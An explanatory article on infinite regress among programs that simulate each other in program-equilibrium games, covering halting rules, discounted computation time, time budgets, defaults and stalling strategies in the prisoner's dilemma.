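# Infinite regress and mismatched time limits among programs that simulate each other

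## Why do two programs that simulate each other never finish?

Infinite regress among programs that simulate each other is a problem in game theory and the theory of computation. It arises when two programs play a game for their owners and each picks its action by first running the other. The first run starts a second, the second starts a third, and no run ever returns an answer. A time limit can stop this, but the outcome then depends on what each program does when its time is up, and two programs meant to cooperate may end up defecting on each other.

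Most work on the problem uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below come from *Program Equilibrium*, by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, and all later examples use them. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
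| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player always scores higher by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both players defect for this reason, each gets 1, when each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated.

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of an action. Each program receives the other's source code and returns an action, and the two actions determine the payoffs. If player 1 submits p and player 2 submits q, the actions are p(q) and q(p), where p(q) means the output of p when it receives q as input. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player gains by switching to another program while the other player's program stays the same. The term comes from Tennenholtz's 2004 paper *Program Equilibrium*, but the set-up is older. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program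 Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) credits R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 with the first cooperative solutions. Some of the programs below also need their own source code. The rules can supply it, or a program's author can write it as a quine, a program that reproduces its own text.

### Why run the other program at all?

McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz each found the same solution, a program that compares source code without running it. The program cooperates if its partner's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two players who submit this program get 3 each. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

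The weakness of this test is that the two programs must be identical. In an interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld points out that one extra space or a harmless rewording breaks the match. For example, one player might write "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate". Both intended the same thing, but their programs defect and each player gets 1. Oesterheld grants that the test works well enough if the players can talk beforehand and agree on a text. It fails when they write their programs independently. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) consider using a list of acceptable texts, but find this brittle because each player has to know in advance everyone worth cooperating with.

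A player cares about how the partner's program behaves. Van der Hoek and colleagues sketch a test under which a program cooperates if it behaves the same as its partner, however the two are written, but they set it aside as unrealistic because no practical programming language could make that comparison. An easier way to learn about the partner's behaviour is simulation, which runs the partner's code and reads off the action. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, give two reasons to like simulation: it treats programs that act the same in the same way, and it works even on code that nobody can interpret, such as a large neural network.

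The simplest program of this kind, the plain simulator, fits in four lines:

```
plain_simulator(partner):
    action = run partner(plain_simulator)
    if action is cooperate: return cooperate
    return defect
```

The plain simulator matches its partner's move, so the partner gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. The usual argument for defecting therefore doesn't apply against this program.

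In its second line, the plain simulator runs its partner against the simulator itself, since that is the encounter about to take place. Running the partner against something simpler, such as a program that always cooperates, would finish sooner but would not show how the partner acts against the simulator. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* tries this simpler test and then shows how to beat the program that uses it, the tester, with a partner that cooperates with unconditional cooperators and defects against the tester. The tester observes cooperation in its trial run, cooperates in the real game, and gets 0. More generally, the post argues that a partner can always tell such a test from the real encounter, because it can read its opponent's code. The simulator therefore has to put its own code into the trial, which starts the regress.

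### Tracing the runs

The plain simulator finishes when it plays a fixed cooperator, a program that cooperates whatever its input. It runs the cooperator, which returns "cooperate", and copies that move. The nesting depth, the number of simulations running inside one another, is 1, and each player gets 3 points. Defecting would have earned the simulator's owner 5, so copying gives up 2 points against a partner that could not have retaliated. Against a fixed defector, the simulator copies "defect" in the same way, and each player gets 1. The simulator also finishes against the exact-copy program, which compares the two programs' texts, finds a difference and returns "defect", so the simulator defects too.

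Now let both players submit the plain simulator, and call the two copies A and B.

```
A receives B, so it runs B against A
    B receives A, so it runs A against B
        A receives B, so it runs B against A
            B receives A, so it runs A against B
                ...
```

Each call waits for the result of the call it makes. The computer records unfinished calls on the call stack, which here gains an entry at every level and never loses one. A real machine eventually runs out of memory and the program crashes. On the idealised machines of computation theory, which have unlimited memory, the program runs forever. Barasz and colleagues mention the plain simulator only briefly, noting this infinite regress before moving on to other designs. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld says that it "really does just run in circles".

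Running the programs faster would not let them finish. Suppose that A, given B, finished after t steps. Simulating a program takes at least as many steps as running it, and A also does some work of its own, so the run of B against A that it simulates must take fewer than t steps. That run contains a complete run of A against B, which takes fewer steps still. But this inner run is the same program on the same input, and neither program uses random numbers, so it also takes t steps. That would make t less than itself, which is impossible, so A never finishes.

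The argument also applies when A and B are not copies. They can be in different programming languages, as long as each one runs the other against itself before it acts. Checking that a program finishes against its own copy is therefore not enough. For example, a program might cooperate if its opponent's text exactly matches its own, and otherwise simulate the opponent. Two copies of this program finish at once. If the two differ only by a comment, however, the exact-copy test fails, both programs start simulating each other, and neither finishes.

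### Two consistent answers

Running time aside, the plain simulator's rule gives two equations, a = b and b = a, where a is A's action and b is B's. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy these equations. If one player cooperates and the other defects, both equations fail.

Van der Hoek and colleagues make this precise by defining a stable outcome as one in which every condition that a player has attached to an action holds. When both players in the prisoner's dilemma adopt the rule "I cooperate if he cooperates", the only stable outcomes are the two above. When one player cooperates unconditionally and the other keeps the rule, only mutual cooperation is stable, which agrees with the trace against the fixed cooperator. Some combinations of rules have no stable outcome. If A copies B while B does the opposite of A, every pair of actions breaks one of the rules. Barasz and colleagues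 object to the whole approach because it gives several solutions in some cases and none in others, so it does not provide a procedure for choosing an action.

For two plain simulators, the condition on their running time has no solution, while the conditions on their actions have two solutions. Ending the run solves only the first problem. If a device stops the nesting at level 1,000 and supplies an action there, each level above copies that action, up to the top. Both players get 3 if the action is "cooperate" and 1 if it is "defect", so the outcome depends entirely on the device.

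The programs' code doesn't determine whether they should cooperate or defect. If the words "cooperate" and "defect" were swapped throughout the four lines, each program would still copy the other's move. The programmer prefers a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 1, but neither number appears in the program. An argument for mutual cooperation, which Barasz and colleagues trace to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s, holds that two equally rational players in the same situation will reach the same decision. They will therefore either both cooperate or both defect, and cooperating gives them a higher payoff. How similar the players must be for the argument to work is disputed, and it affects a program only if the programmer turns it into an instruction. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) does something similar by having the program cooperate with some small probability before it simulates anything.

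### Can a program detect the loop?

A simulator cannot always check in advance whether its partner will ever answer, because a check that worked for every program would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 to be unsolvable. If a detector could correctly report whether any given program finishes on any given input, someone could write a program z that takes a program p and runs the detector on p with p's own text as input. Program z then runs forever if the detector reports that p finishes, and stops if it reports that p does not. When z is given its own text, it stops exactly when the detector reports that it runs forever, so the detector is wrong about z.

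A player in an unrestricted program game may submit any program, including z, so no simulator can screen every partner in advance. Rice's theorem extends the result from finishing to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as "cooperates with me". No method can decide from the source text of every program whether it has such a property. Cooper and colleagues need to know whether a simulated program's output depends on its private random numbers. Because of the theorem, they cannot test for that, so they use the easier test of whether the program reads those numbers at all.

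Although no program can detect every infinite loop, a program can still detect particular ones. For example, a simulator could keep a list of the calls in progress, each with its input, and stop as soon as a new call matches one on the list. If the programs use no random numbers, the step-counting argument above proves that a run with such a repeat will never finish. In the trace of A and B, the third line repeats the first, so this check would detect the loop almost immediately.

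Checking for repeated calls is also easy to get around, by accident or on purpose. Suppose that each time B runs A, it passes A a copy of B with one more character in a comment. The simulations still nest forever, but no call ever repeats exactly. A simulator that does catch the loop still has to return something, so it again has to choose between the two consistent answers.

Another solution is to restrict which programs may play. Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, shows that two algorithms that know each other can act rationally if the game belongs to a natural class of solvable games and opponents also use rational algorithms. Tennenholtz allows only loop-free programs, which always stop.

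### When only one side simulates

The regress requires each program to simulate the other. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other, who cannot simulate back, so the run always ends. When the simulator uses this option, the simulated player has in effect moved first, as in a Stackelberg game, where a leader commits to an action and a follower responds to it.

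In the prisoner's dilemma, though, a simulation that finishes is not enough to produce cooperation. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulating player makes the best reply to whatever the simulation reveals, which in this game is always to defect. The simulated player can foresee that and defects too, so both get 1. One-way simulation does better in their trust games, where the simulator's best reply to a trustworthy partner is to trust it.

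The plain simulator avoids this problem because its code commits it to copying, even when copying is not the best reply. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld observes that the plain simulator would work if the players submitted their programs in sequence. The first player submits the plain simulator. The second reads it, sees that cooperating earns 3 points and defecting earns 1, and submits a program that always cooperates. The run ends at nesting depth 1, and each player gets 3 points.

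A plain simulator and a fixed cooperator finish when paired, but they are not a program equilibrium when both players submit at the same time. The fixed cooperator is a best reply to the plain simulator, but a player who expects a fixed cooperator earns 5 by submitting a fixed defector and only 3 by submitting the plain simulator. Each player has a reason to make cooperation conditional on what the other's program does. If both do so by submitting the plain simulator, neither program returns an action.

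## What do the rules of the game say about a program that never answers?

The payoff table of the prisoner's dilemma has no cell for a program that runs forever. Until the rules fill that gap, two plain simulators have no payoffs, and nobody can say whether either player would gain by switching. Authors have filled it in several ways, and their choices matter most when a player submits a non-finishing program on purpose. Suppose player 1 submits the following program, called the threat program below:

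```
threat_program(partner):
    action = run partner(threat_program)
    if action is cooperate: return defect
    loop forever
```

Against a fixed cooperator, this earns 5 points for player 1 and 0 for player 2. Player 2 would like to switch to a fixed defector, but then player 1's program never answers. Whether the switch helps player 2 depends on the rule for programs that never answer.

### Admitting only programs that stop

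Tennenholtz excludes programs that never answer by restricting the programming language. A program can store a value, compare two items, branch with "if, then, else", and choose an action with a command called DO, but it can't loop or run another program. Execution moves forward through the text and stops at the first DO it reaches, so a program is sure to answer if every branch ends in a DO.

Nobody can write the plain simulator or the threat program in this language. The exact-copy program can still be written because it treats its partner's program as a file. Comparing two finite files always ends, and a DO follows whether or not they match. The equilibrium argument is unchanged. Under this rule, however, a program can learn nothing about its partner except what its text looks like.

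Even so, the language supports many outcomes. Tennenholtz proves a folk theorem, a result about which payoffs equilibria can reach. In this case, equilibria can reach any payoffs that the players could produce by randomising independently, as long as each player gets at least their threat point. The threat point is the lowest payoff that the others can impose on a player who responds as well as possible, and in the prisoner's dilemma it is 1.

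Tennenholtz would also accept a richer language if every program reached an action whatever the other players submitted. The plain simulator fails that test because it never reaches an action against a copy of itself. If a player submits an invalid program, Tennenholtz proposes giving that player a very low payoff and everyone else a very high one. But in a richer language, no referee could check every program, because that would require solving the halting problem.

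Later work often assumes that the programs halt. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) does so and calls the assumption standard. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) requires a "mutually halting" set, in which every program halts against every member, including itself. The set must contain the fixed cooperator and the fixed defector, which excludes the threat program because it loops against the fixed defector. The plain simulator is also excluded because it doesn't halt against itself.

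Mutual halting is a condition on a whole set of programs, so it does not always settle whether a single program is allowed. For example, a mutually halting set can contain a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and simulates all others, or a version that differs only in a comment, but not both. Someone must therefore choose the set before players can write their programs independently.

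Oesterheld also mentions the option of counting a failure to halt as a default action, such as defecting. Two plain simulators then get 1 each. They are not in equilibrium, because either player could get 3 by switching to a fixed cooperator. The threat program also stops working, because its loop now counts as defection and player 2 gets 1 by defecting against it but 0 by cooperating. No referee can apply this rule exactly, because a program that has not finished may still finish later. Real tournaments therefore score time-outs instead.

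### Charging for time

Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008 working paper, published 2009) allows any program but discounts payoffs for running time. If a player's program takes t steps, the rules multiply that player's payoff by δ^t, where δ is slightly below 1. Fortnow suggests about 1 − 10⁻¹² for the technology of the time. The idea comes from economics, where a dollar today is worth more than a dollar next year.

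A player whose program never halts gets zero. If the other player's program did halt, that player gets the best payoff its action could have brought, discounted only for its own running time. Applied to the prisoner's dilemma, and leaving out the discount, the rule gives this table:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects | Player 2 never halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 0 |
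| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| **Player 1 never halts** | 0, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

Two plain simulators get 0 each, which is worse than mutual defection. Either player would get almost 3 by switching to a fixed cooperator. The threat program backfires because if player 2 defects against it, player 2 gets almost 5 and player 1 gets 0.

Fortnow notes that the paper's results would also hold if the rules discounted each payoff by both programs' running times, but doesn't want to penalise one player for the other's slow program. The threat program gives another reason to avoid that version. Its endless loop would reduce player 2's payoff to 0 as well, whether player 2 cooperated or defected, so player 2 would have no reason to switch.

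The rule also depends on where zero falls on the payoff scale. In ordinary game theory, subtracting 2 from every payoff, which gives 3, 1, −1 and −2, doesn't change the game. But with these payoffs, a player who expects defection would rather loop forever and get 0 than defect and get −1. Fortnow's model therefore needs payoffs of zero or more.

### Simulating only a deviator

The programs in Fortnow's equilibrium compare texts first and simulate only if the texts don't match. With mutual cooperation as the target, the program looks like this:

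```
fortnow_program(partner):
    if partner is the agreed program: return cooperate
    action = run partner(fortnow_program)
    return the reply to action that gives partner's owner the least
```

If both players submit this program, neither copy reaches the simulation step, and each player gets 3δ^t, where t is the number of steps the comparison takes. If player 2 submits a different program that halts, player 1's program simulates it to get its action and then defects, because defecting minimizes player 2's payoff whichever action player 2 takes. Player 2 then gets at most 1. If player 2 submits a plain simulator, the two programs simulate each other endlessly and both players get 0. Submitting the same program is therefore better for player 2 than defecting at once as long as 3δ^t is more than about 1. With Fortnow's suggested δ, that holds for t up to roughly 1.1 trillion steps.

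Player 1's program puts no limit on its simulation, so if its partner loops forever, player 1 also gets 0. The equilibrium still holds because it requires only that a player who switches programs doesn't gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, player 1 would do better against a looping partner with the exact-copy program, which would defect without running its partner's program and earn almost 5 under Fortnow's rules.

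Simulation is useful in games where the right punishment depends on what the deviator does. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, with the winner getting 1 and the loser 0. A punisher who cannot see the deviator's coin can only randomise, so the deviator still wins half the time. Fortnow's punisher runs the deviator's program first and always wins. The deviator cannot prevent this by randomising, because Fortnow requires the programs themselves to be deterministic.

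The players can still randomise over which program to submit, and Fortnow uses this to coordinate their actions. Each player writes a random string of bits into their program. Each program then combines the two strings, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, and looks up the result in an agreed list of action pairs. In the prisoner's dilemma, one bit is enough to choose between the two outcomes in which only one player cooperates. For example, 0 could mean that only player 1 cooperates and 1 that only player 2 does. Each player then averages 2.5. Neither can make one outcome more likely by choosing their own bit, because the other player's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

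Fortnow's folk theorem covers any such joint distribution over action pairs that gives each player at least what a deviator could get against a punisher who sees the deviator's action. For any margin, there is a δ close enough to 1 that some equilibrium's payoffs fall within that margin of the intended ones. The match is only approximate, partly because comparing the programs takes time.

The theorem has one more condition, a "non-empty interior": each player must have some possible payoff above the level to which punishment can hold that player. The prisoner's dilemma passes, since 5 is more than 1. Fortnow gives a game that fails:

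| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the players want average payoffs of 1 and 3, which they would get by playing Up with Left half the time and Down with Right the other half. Player 1 can never get more than 1, and Up always gives player 1 exactly that. So player 1 does better by playing Up immediately, without spending time reading the other program, and no punishment can prevent this. If player 1's program instead acts immediately and only sometimes plays Up, player 2 gains by always playing Left. That moves the payoffs away from 1 and 3, so no equilibrium comes close to them.

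### When one player's computer is faster

Fortnow's program game uses the same δ for both players. *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2009) gives each player a separate discount rate, r, and multiplies the payoff by (1 − r)^t. The rate can represent impatience or computing power. If both players' payoffs halve every second, a computer that performs a million operations a second has a rate of about 10⁻⁶ per operation, and one that performs a trillion has a rate of about 10⁻¹².

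The programs in this model do not read each other's code, so it is not a program game. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. Fortnow and Santhanam prove that, as both rates approach zero, every Nash equilibrium of a finite game carries over to this model with the same payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma has only one Nash equilibrium, mutual defection, so discounting payoffs for computing time does not produce cooperation by itself. In Fortnow's earlier game, cooperation depends on the programs being able to read each other's code.

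Unequal speeds matter more in a game called Largest Integer. Each player names a whole number, the larger number wins 100, and a tie gives each player 50. The game normally has no equilibrium, because a player can always name a larger number. With discounting, it has equilibria in which both players receive almost nothing. In Fortnow and Santhanam's talk on the paper, for example, both name 2 to the power (1/r₁² + 1/r₂²), where r₁ and r₂ are their discount rates. Writing a number that long takes so much time that discounting removes almost all of the payoff.

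If player 2's rate is below the square of player 1's, player 2 can win. For example, with rates of 10⁻⁶ for player 1 and 10⁻¹³ for player 2, writing a billion-digit number would wipe out player 1's payoff even at one step per digit, but reduce player 2's by only about 0.01%. The race is unnecessary when the programs can read each other. Fortnow's programs for this game both output 1 and split the pot. If one meets a program with a different text, it runs that program and outputs a number one larger than that program's.

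The amount of computation required also affects who wins when Alice sends Bob a number and Bob tries to factor it. Under standard game theory, Bob wins because the analysis ignores how much computation factoring takes. Fortnow and Santhanam show that if factoring is hard on average, there is an equilibrium in which Alice wins. If factoring is easy on average and Bob's computer is sufficiently faster than Alice's, Bob wins in every equilibrium.

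In Fortnow's program game, if the players had separate discount rates, each would have a different limit on how long it could run and still benefit from conforming. At a rate of 10⁻⁶ per step, getting 3 after reading the partner's program is better than getting 1 immediately only if the reading takes less than about 1.1 million steps. The agreed program would have to be short enough for the slower player.

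Fortnow and Santhanam prefer discounting to a fixed deadline because a player who needs 101 seconds should not lose everything when the limit is 100. Discounting gives players a reason to avoid the plain simulator, but it does not stop a program that is already running, so players are left to write their own stopping rule.

### Leaving the payoff undefined

Cooper and colleagues define payoffs only for programs that halt against each other with probability 1. Two plain simulators never halt against each other, so their payoffs are undefined. When Cooper and colleagues check whether a player could gain by switching programs, they consider only programs that halt against the partner's program.

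On its own, this rule would make the threat program effective. Suppose player 1 submits the threat program and player 2 submits a fixed cooperator, for payoffs of 5 and 0. If player 2 switches to a program that defects, player 1's program loops, so the comparison excludes that switch. Every remaining program for player 2 also cooperates and gets 0. The pair would then count as a program equilibrium, even though player 2 could secure at least 1 by defecting in the original game.

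Cooper and colleagues exclude such cases for simulation-based programs in general by requiring the programs to halt against each other "output independently". The programs must halt with probability 1, and must still do so if any one of them is replaced by another program that halts on every input where the original does. The replacement may choose different actions, so halting cannot depend on which action a program chooses.

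The threat program and the fixed cooperator fail this test. A fixed defector halts on every input, as the fixed cooperator does, but replacing the cooperator with the defector makes the threat program loop. A plain simulator paired with a fixed cooperator passes, because the simulator copies whatever action the replacement returns and then stops. Two plain simulators fail before any substitution, because they simulate each other forever.

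Under this condition, a player can always switch to a program that plays a safe strategy, and the switch will count. Every equilibrium must therefore give each player at least the threat point, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. Programs can still punish a defector by defecting, but not by never finishing. Cooper and colleagues prove that their programs, which build on Oesterheld's idea of sometimes acting without simulating, satisfy the condition.

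## What does a time limit do, and which default preserves cooperation?

A plain simulator can avoid running forever by limiting its simulation. The limit is its budget, and the action it takes when the budget runs out is its default. In the program below, b is the budget and d is the default:

```
limited_simulator(partner):
    run partner(limited_simulator) for at most b steps
    if the run returned an action: return that action
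    return d
```

This program halts against every partner, including one that loops forever, so two of them playing each other always receive payoffs. They also meet the condition that Cooper and colleagues impose to keep players from gaining by never halting.

The default has no effect against a fixed cooperator or a fixed defector, because those programs answer almost at once. When two plain simulators play each other, at least one always runs out of budget and uses its default.

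### Which program runs out of budget?

Call the programs A and B, with budgets b_A and b_B and defaults d_A and d_B. Each budget counts the partner's steps, so A gives up once the simulated B has taken b_A steps. Suppose that a simulator spends c steps on each step of the program it simulates, where c, the overhead factor, is at least 1. Suppose also that it spends s steps on set-up, such as loading the partner's code, where s is more than 0. If A and B take T_A and T_B steps in the real game, then:

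- T_A = s + c × (T_B or b_A, whichever is smaller)
- T_B = s + c × (T_A or b_B, whichever is smaller)

The following calculation uses these two equations and is not a published result. If neither program ran out of budget, A would take s + c·T_B steps, more than B takes, and B would take s + c·T_A steps, more than A takes. These can't both be true, so at least one program times out.

Suppose A times out. It has then taken s + c·b_A steps, and it returns d_A. If B's budget covers that many steps, B sees A return d_A and copies it. If not, B times out too and returns d_B. The same reasoning applies with the letters swapped, which leaves three cases:

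| Budgets | Which program times out | A plays | B plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| b_B ≥ c·b_A + s | only A | d_A | d_A |
| b_A ≥ c·b_B + s | only B | d_B | d_B |
| neither of these | both | d_A | d_B |

For example, let c = 2, s = 10 and b_A = 1,000. If A times out, it does so after 10 + 2 × 1,000 = 2,010 steps. If b_B is 10,000, B waits long enough to see A's default and copies it. B then takes 10 + 2 × 2,010 = 4,030 steps, more than the 1,000 that A allows, so A does time out.

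If b_B is 1,500, B gives up on A before step 2,010. By then B has taken 3,010 steps, which is still more than A allows, so both programs time out and each plays its own default.

In these runs, the budget cuts the regress short. When A allows B 1,000 steps, B uses 10 for set-up and can use the other 990 to run 495 steps of A. That inner A can run 242 steps of another B, and the next levels get 116, 53, 21 and 5 steps. Five steps don't cover the set-up, so the nesting ends at the seventh simulation. None of the inner programs has used up its own budget by then, so only A's own default determines what A does. With c = 2, doubling the budget adds only about one level. A budget of a million steps would add about ten levels, and B would still not return an answer.

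Both programs can time out even when their budgets differ quite a lot. With b_A at 1,000, both time out for any b_B from 496 to 2,009. A slower simulator widens this range, from 991 to 1,009 at c = 1 to between 10 and 100,009 at c = 100. Equal budgets always fall inside the range. If the programs have different overheads, B's budget must be large enough to cover A's overhead, because B has to run through A's simulation.

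### What the defaults do to the outcome

The table gives the result for each pair of defaults, with the same c and s as before and A's payoff first.

| A's default, B's default | Budgets 1,000 and 10,000 | Budgets 1,000 and 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | both cooperate: 3, 3 | both cooperate: 3, 3 |
| cooperate, defect | both cooperate: 3, 3 | only A cooperates: 0, 5 |
| defect, cooperate | both defect: 1, 1 | only B cooperates: 5, 0 |
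| defect, defect | both defect: 1, 1 | both defect: 1, 1 |

When the time limits are far apart, the program with the shorter limit determines both actions. Its owner has in effect moved first and does best by making cooperation the default, which earns 3 points instead of 1. The other program's default has no effect.

When the budgets are similar, the simulations use up time without changing the outcome. Choosing a default then amounts to choosing an action in the original prisoner's dilemma, so defaulting to defection always earns more. Duclaux and colleagues prove a similar result for two programs that search for proofs up to the same length. If one defaults to defection and the other to cooperation, each plays its default.

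A larger budget can therefore lower its owner's payoff. Suppose B defaults to defection with a budget of 1,500, and A defaults to cooperation. If A's budget is 745 or less, B's simulation shows A cooperating and B copies it, so A's owner gets 3. If A's budget is between 746 and 3,009, both programs time out and A's owner gets 0. At 3,010 or more, A runs long enough to reach B's default and copies it, so both players get 1. A player who wants to cooperate should have its program time out early, before the partner's does.

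A can stop a simulation early and still cooperate conditionally. A budget of 745 steps is plenty to detect a program that always defects, because such a program answers in a step or two. However, A gets less information about slower partners, and treats a program that defects after 800 steps as if it might have cooperated.

### Defaulting to defection

Defection looks like the cautious default. If the programs use no random numbers and measure their time limits in steps, a plain simulator that defaults to defection never gets a payoff of 0. It cooperates only after seeing its partner cooperate in a simulation, and the real partner then cooperates too.

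But if both players submit this program with the same budget, both copies time out and each player gets 1, even though each may have meant to cooperate with anyone who would cooperate back. Either player could get 3 by switching to a program that always cooperates, so the pair is not a program equilibrium. The same is true under the rule that counts a failure to halt as defection.

A player could also get 3 by keeping the plain simulator, changing its default to cooperation and cutting its budget. If the other copy has a budget of 1,000, a budget of 495 is small enough. This change is safer than submitting a fixed cooperator because the new program still defects against a fixed defector.

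A program that defaults to defection also defects against cooperators that are slow to answer. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives the example of BudgetBot, a plain simulator that allows its partner one second and defects if time runs out. Its partner is an inspector, which reads code instead of running it. The inspector replaces each call in the other program's code that would simulate the inspector with the answer "cooperate", then checks whether the edited program could still defect.

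BudgetBot passes this check. With the simulation edited out, BudgetBot has nothing slow to run, so its timer can't go off and the inspector cooperates. In the real game, though, BudgetBot has to run the inspector, and if the analysis takes longer than a second, BudgetBot defects. The inspector's owner then gets 0 and BudgetBot's owner gets 5, although each program was prepared to cooperate with the other. According to the post, BudgetBot can time out in the same way against programs that sometimes cooperate without simulating.

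The inspector was right about how BudgetBot treats a partner it has seen cooperate, but missed the possibility that BudgetBot would run out of time before seeing this. If BudgetBot defaulted to cooperation instead, both players would get 3.

### Defaulting to cooperation, and stalling

Two plain simulators that default to cooperation do cooperate, at any budgets, and each player gets 3. The trouble is that a partner can trigger the default on purpose. This is called stalling, and it takes very little code:

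```
staller(partner):
    read the partner's budget b from its code
    do b + 1 steps of pointless work
    return defect
```

If A has a budget of 1,000 steps, it simulates the staller for that long, gets no answer and cooperates. The staller defects soon afterwards, so the staller's owner gets 5 and A's owner gets 0. Two plain simulators that default to cooperation are therefore not an equilibrium either, since a player can gain 2 points by switching to the staller.

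Stalling can also be unintentional. In the table above, with budgets of 1,000 and 1,500, a program B that defaults to defection takes 3,010 steps and then defects against A, which has already settled on cooperation. A's owner gets the same result as if B had stalled deliberately.

Rules against programs that never halt do not prevent stalling, because a staller always halts. It therefore passes Cooper and colleagues' test and avoids the zero payoff that Fortnow gives to a program that runs forever.

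A simulator also cannot reliably recognise a staller from its source code. Rice's theorem rules out a general test for eventual defection, and the budget keeps the simulator from running the program long enough to find out. A simulator could look for an empty loop that counts to 1,001, but whoever wrote the staller could replace the loop with a long calculation that looks useful. Honest programs may also need more than 1,000 steps.

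#### Can the rules make stalling too expensive?

Raising the budget only makes the staller run longer. That could discourage stalling if running time lowered payoffs, as it does in Fortnow's game. But with Fortnow's suggested δ, running for 1,001 steps lowers the payoff to the staller's owner by only about a billionth.

Discounting also doesn't make a second plain simulator a better choice than a staller. The staller takes a little over 1,000 steps to exhaust a budget of 1,000. A second plain simulator with the same budget takes 2,010 steps, so its owner gets the smaller payoff and loses more to discounting.

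An immediate cooperator earns 3 with almost no discount, while a staller earns 5δ^b, so the immediate cooperator does better only when the budget b is more than about 511 billion steps. With c = 2 and budgets that large, two plain simulators that default to cooperation would each run for over a trillion steps. Discounting would cut their owners' payoffs from 3 to about 1.08, barely more than they would get by defecting at once. Either owner would gain by switching to the immediate cooperator.

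A shared deadline has a similar weakness. Filan (2026) mentions a tournament that disqualified programs for running too long. If the deadline is 10,000 steps, with c = 2 and s = 10, a simulator can simulate at most 4,995 steps and still have time to play its default. A staller can outlast that simulation by running a few steps past 4,995, with about half of its allowed time left. Each simulated step takes the simulator at least one step of its own, so it can never set a budget longer than the deadline.

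### Defaulting at random

A third option is to cooperate with a fixed probability q after a time-out. The staller then gets 5 with probability q and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4q. If both players submit the plain simulator and the two defaults are independent, each player averages 1 + 3q − q². A player who switches to a fixed cooperator still gets 3, because that program answers in time and the default is not used.

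| Chance of cooperating after a time-out | Keep the plain simulator | Switch to a fixed cooperator | Switch to a staller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.29 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 2.89 | 3 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

In every row, a player can get a higher payoff by switching programs. The better switch is to the fixed cooperator when q is below one half and to the staller when q is above one half. A small q makes stalling unattractive but leaves the two simulators mostly defecting on each other, while a large q leaves them mostly cooperating but makes stalling attractive.

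Randomising also means that programs with very different budgets no longer reliably choose the same action. B copies the action of the simulated A, but the real A makes a separate random choice. If q is one half, the two real actions differ half the time, and when they differ, one player gets 0.

### Why no pair of budgets and defaults works

In the examples so far, both programs have the same default, but a short argument covers every combination of defaults. It assumes only that each program's time budget is long enough to run a fixed cooperator.

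A player who faces a plain simulator can always get 3 by submitting a fixed cooperator. So if two plain simulators are in equilibrium, each player must get at least 3, for a total of at least 6. The payoffs add up to 6 if both programs cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does, so both must cooperate every time. As the equations showed, at least one of the programs times out, so its default must be cooperation. The other player can then get 5 by switching to a staller, which means that no two plain simulators are in equilibrium.

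The assumption about budgets excludes one trivial case. A simulator with a budget of zero that defaults to defection always defects, and two programs that always defect are an equilibrium in which each player gets 1.

The argument also assumes that the default doesn't depend on the partner. A program could instead compare texts after a time-out, cooperating if its partner is an exact copy and defecting otherwise. Two copies then get 3 each, a staller gets only 1, and the pair is an equilibrium. But the two copies cooperate only because their texts match, so cooperation breaks down if the texts differ at all, as it does with the exact-copy program. The simulation still lets the program cooperate with fast partners, such as a fixed cooperator, that the exact-copy program would defect against.

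### Sharing one allotment of steps

As an alternative to separate budgets, a comment on *A failed solution to open-source game theory* suggests giving each program a single allotment of steps, which the commenter calls "gas". A program that simulates its partner passes on part of its allotment, and the simulated program can pass on part of what it received.

Sharing a time budget changes where the answer comes from. The outermost program times out first when each program has its own budget. If they share one, a program can detect that too few steps remain to simulate anything and immediately play its default. That answer then passes back up through all the levels.

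Suppose that each player's program starts with 1,000 steps in the real game, again with c = 2 and s = 10, and passes on as much as it can. In A's run, the allotments are:

| Program | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps received | 1,000 | 495 | 242 | 116 | 53 | 21 | 5 |

The last program is a copy of A, so the real A plays A's default. B's run has the same allotments but starts and ends with B, so B plays B's default. If A defaults to cooperation and B to defection, A's owner gets 0 and B's owner gets 5.

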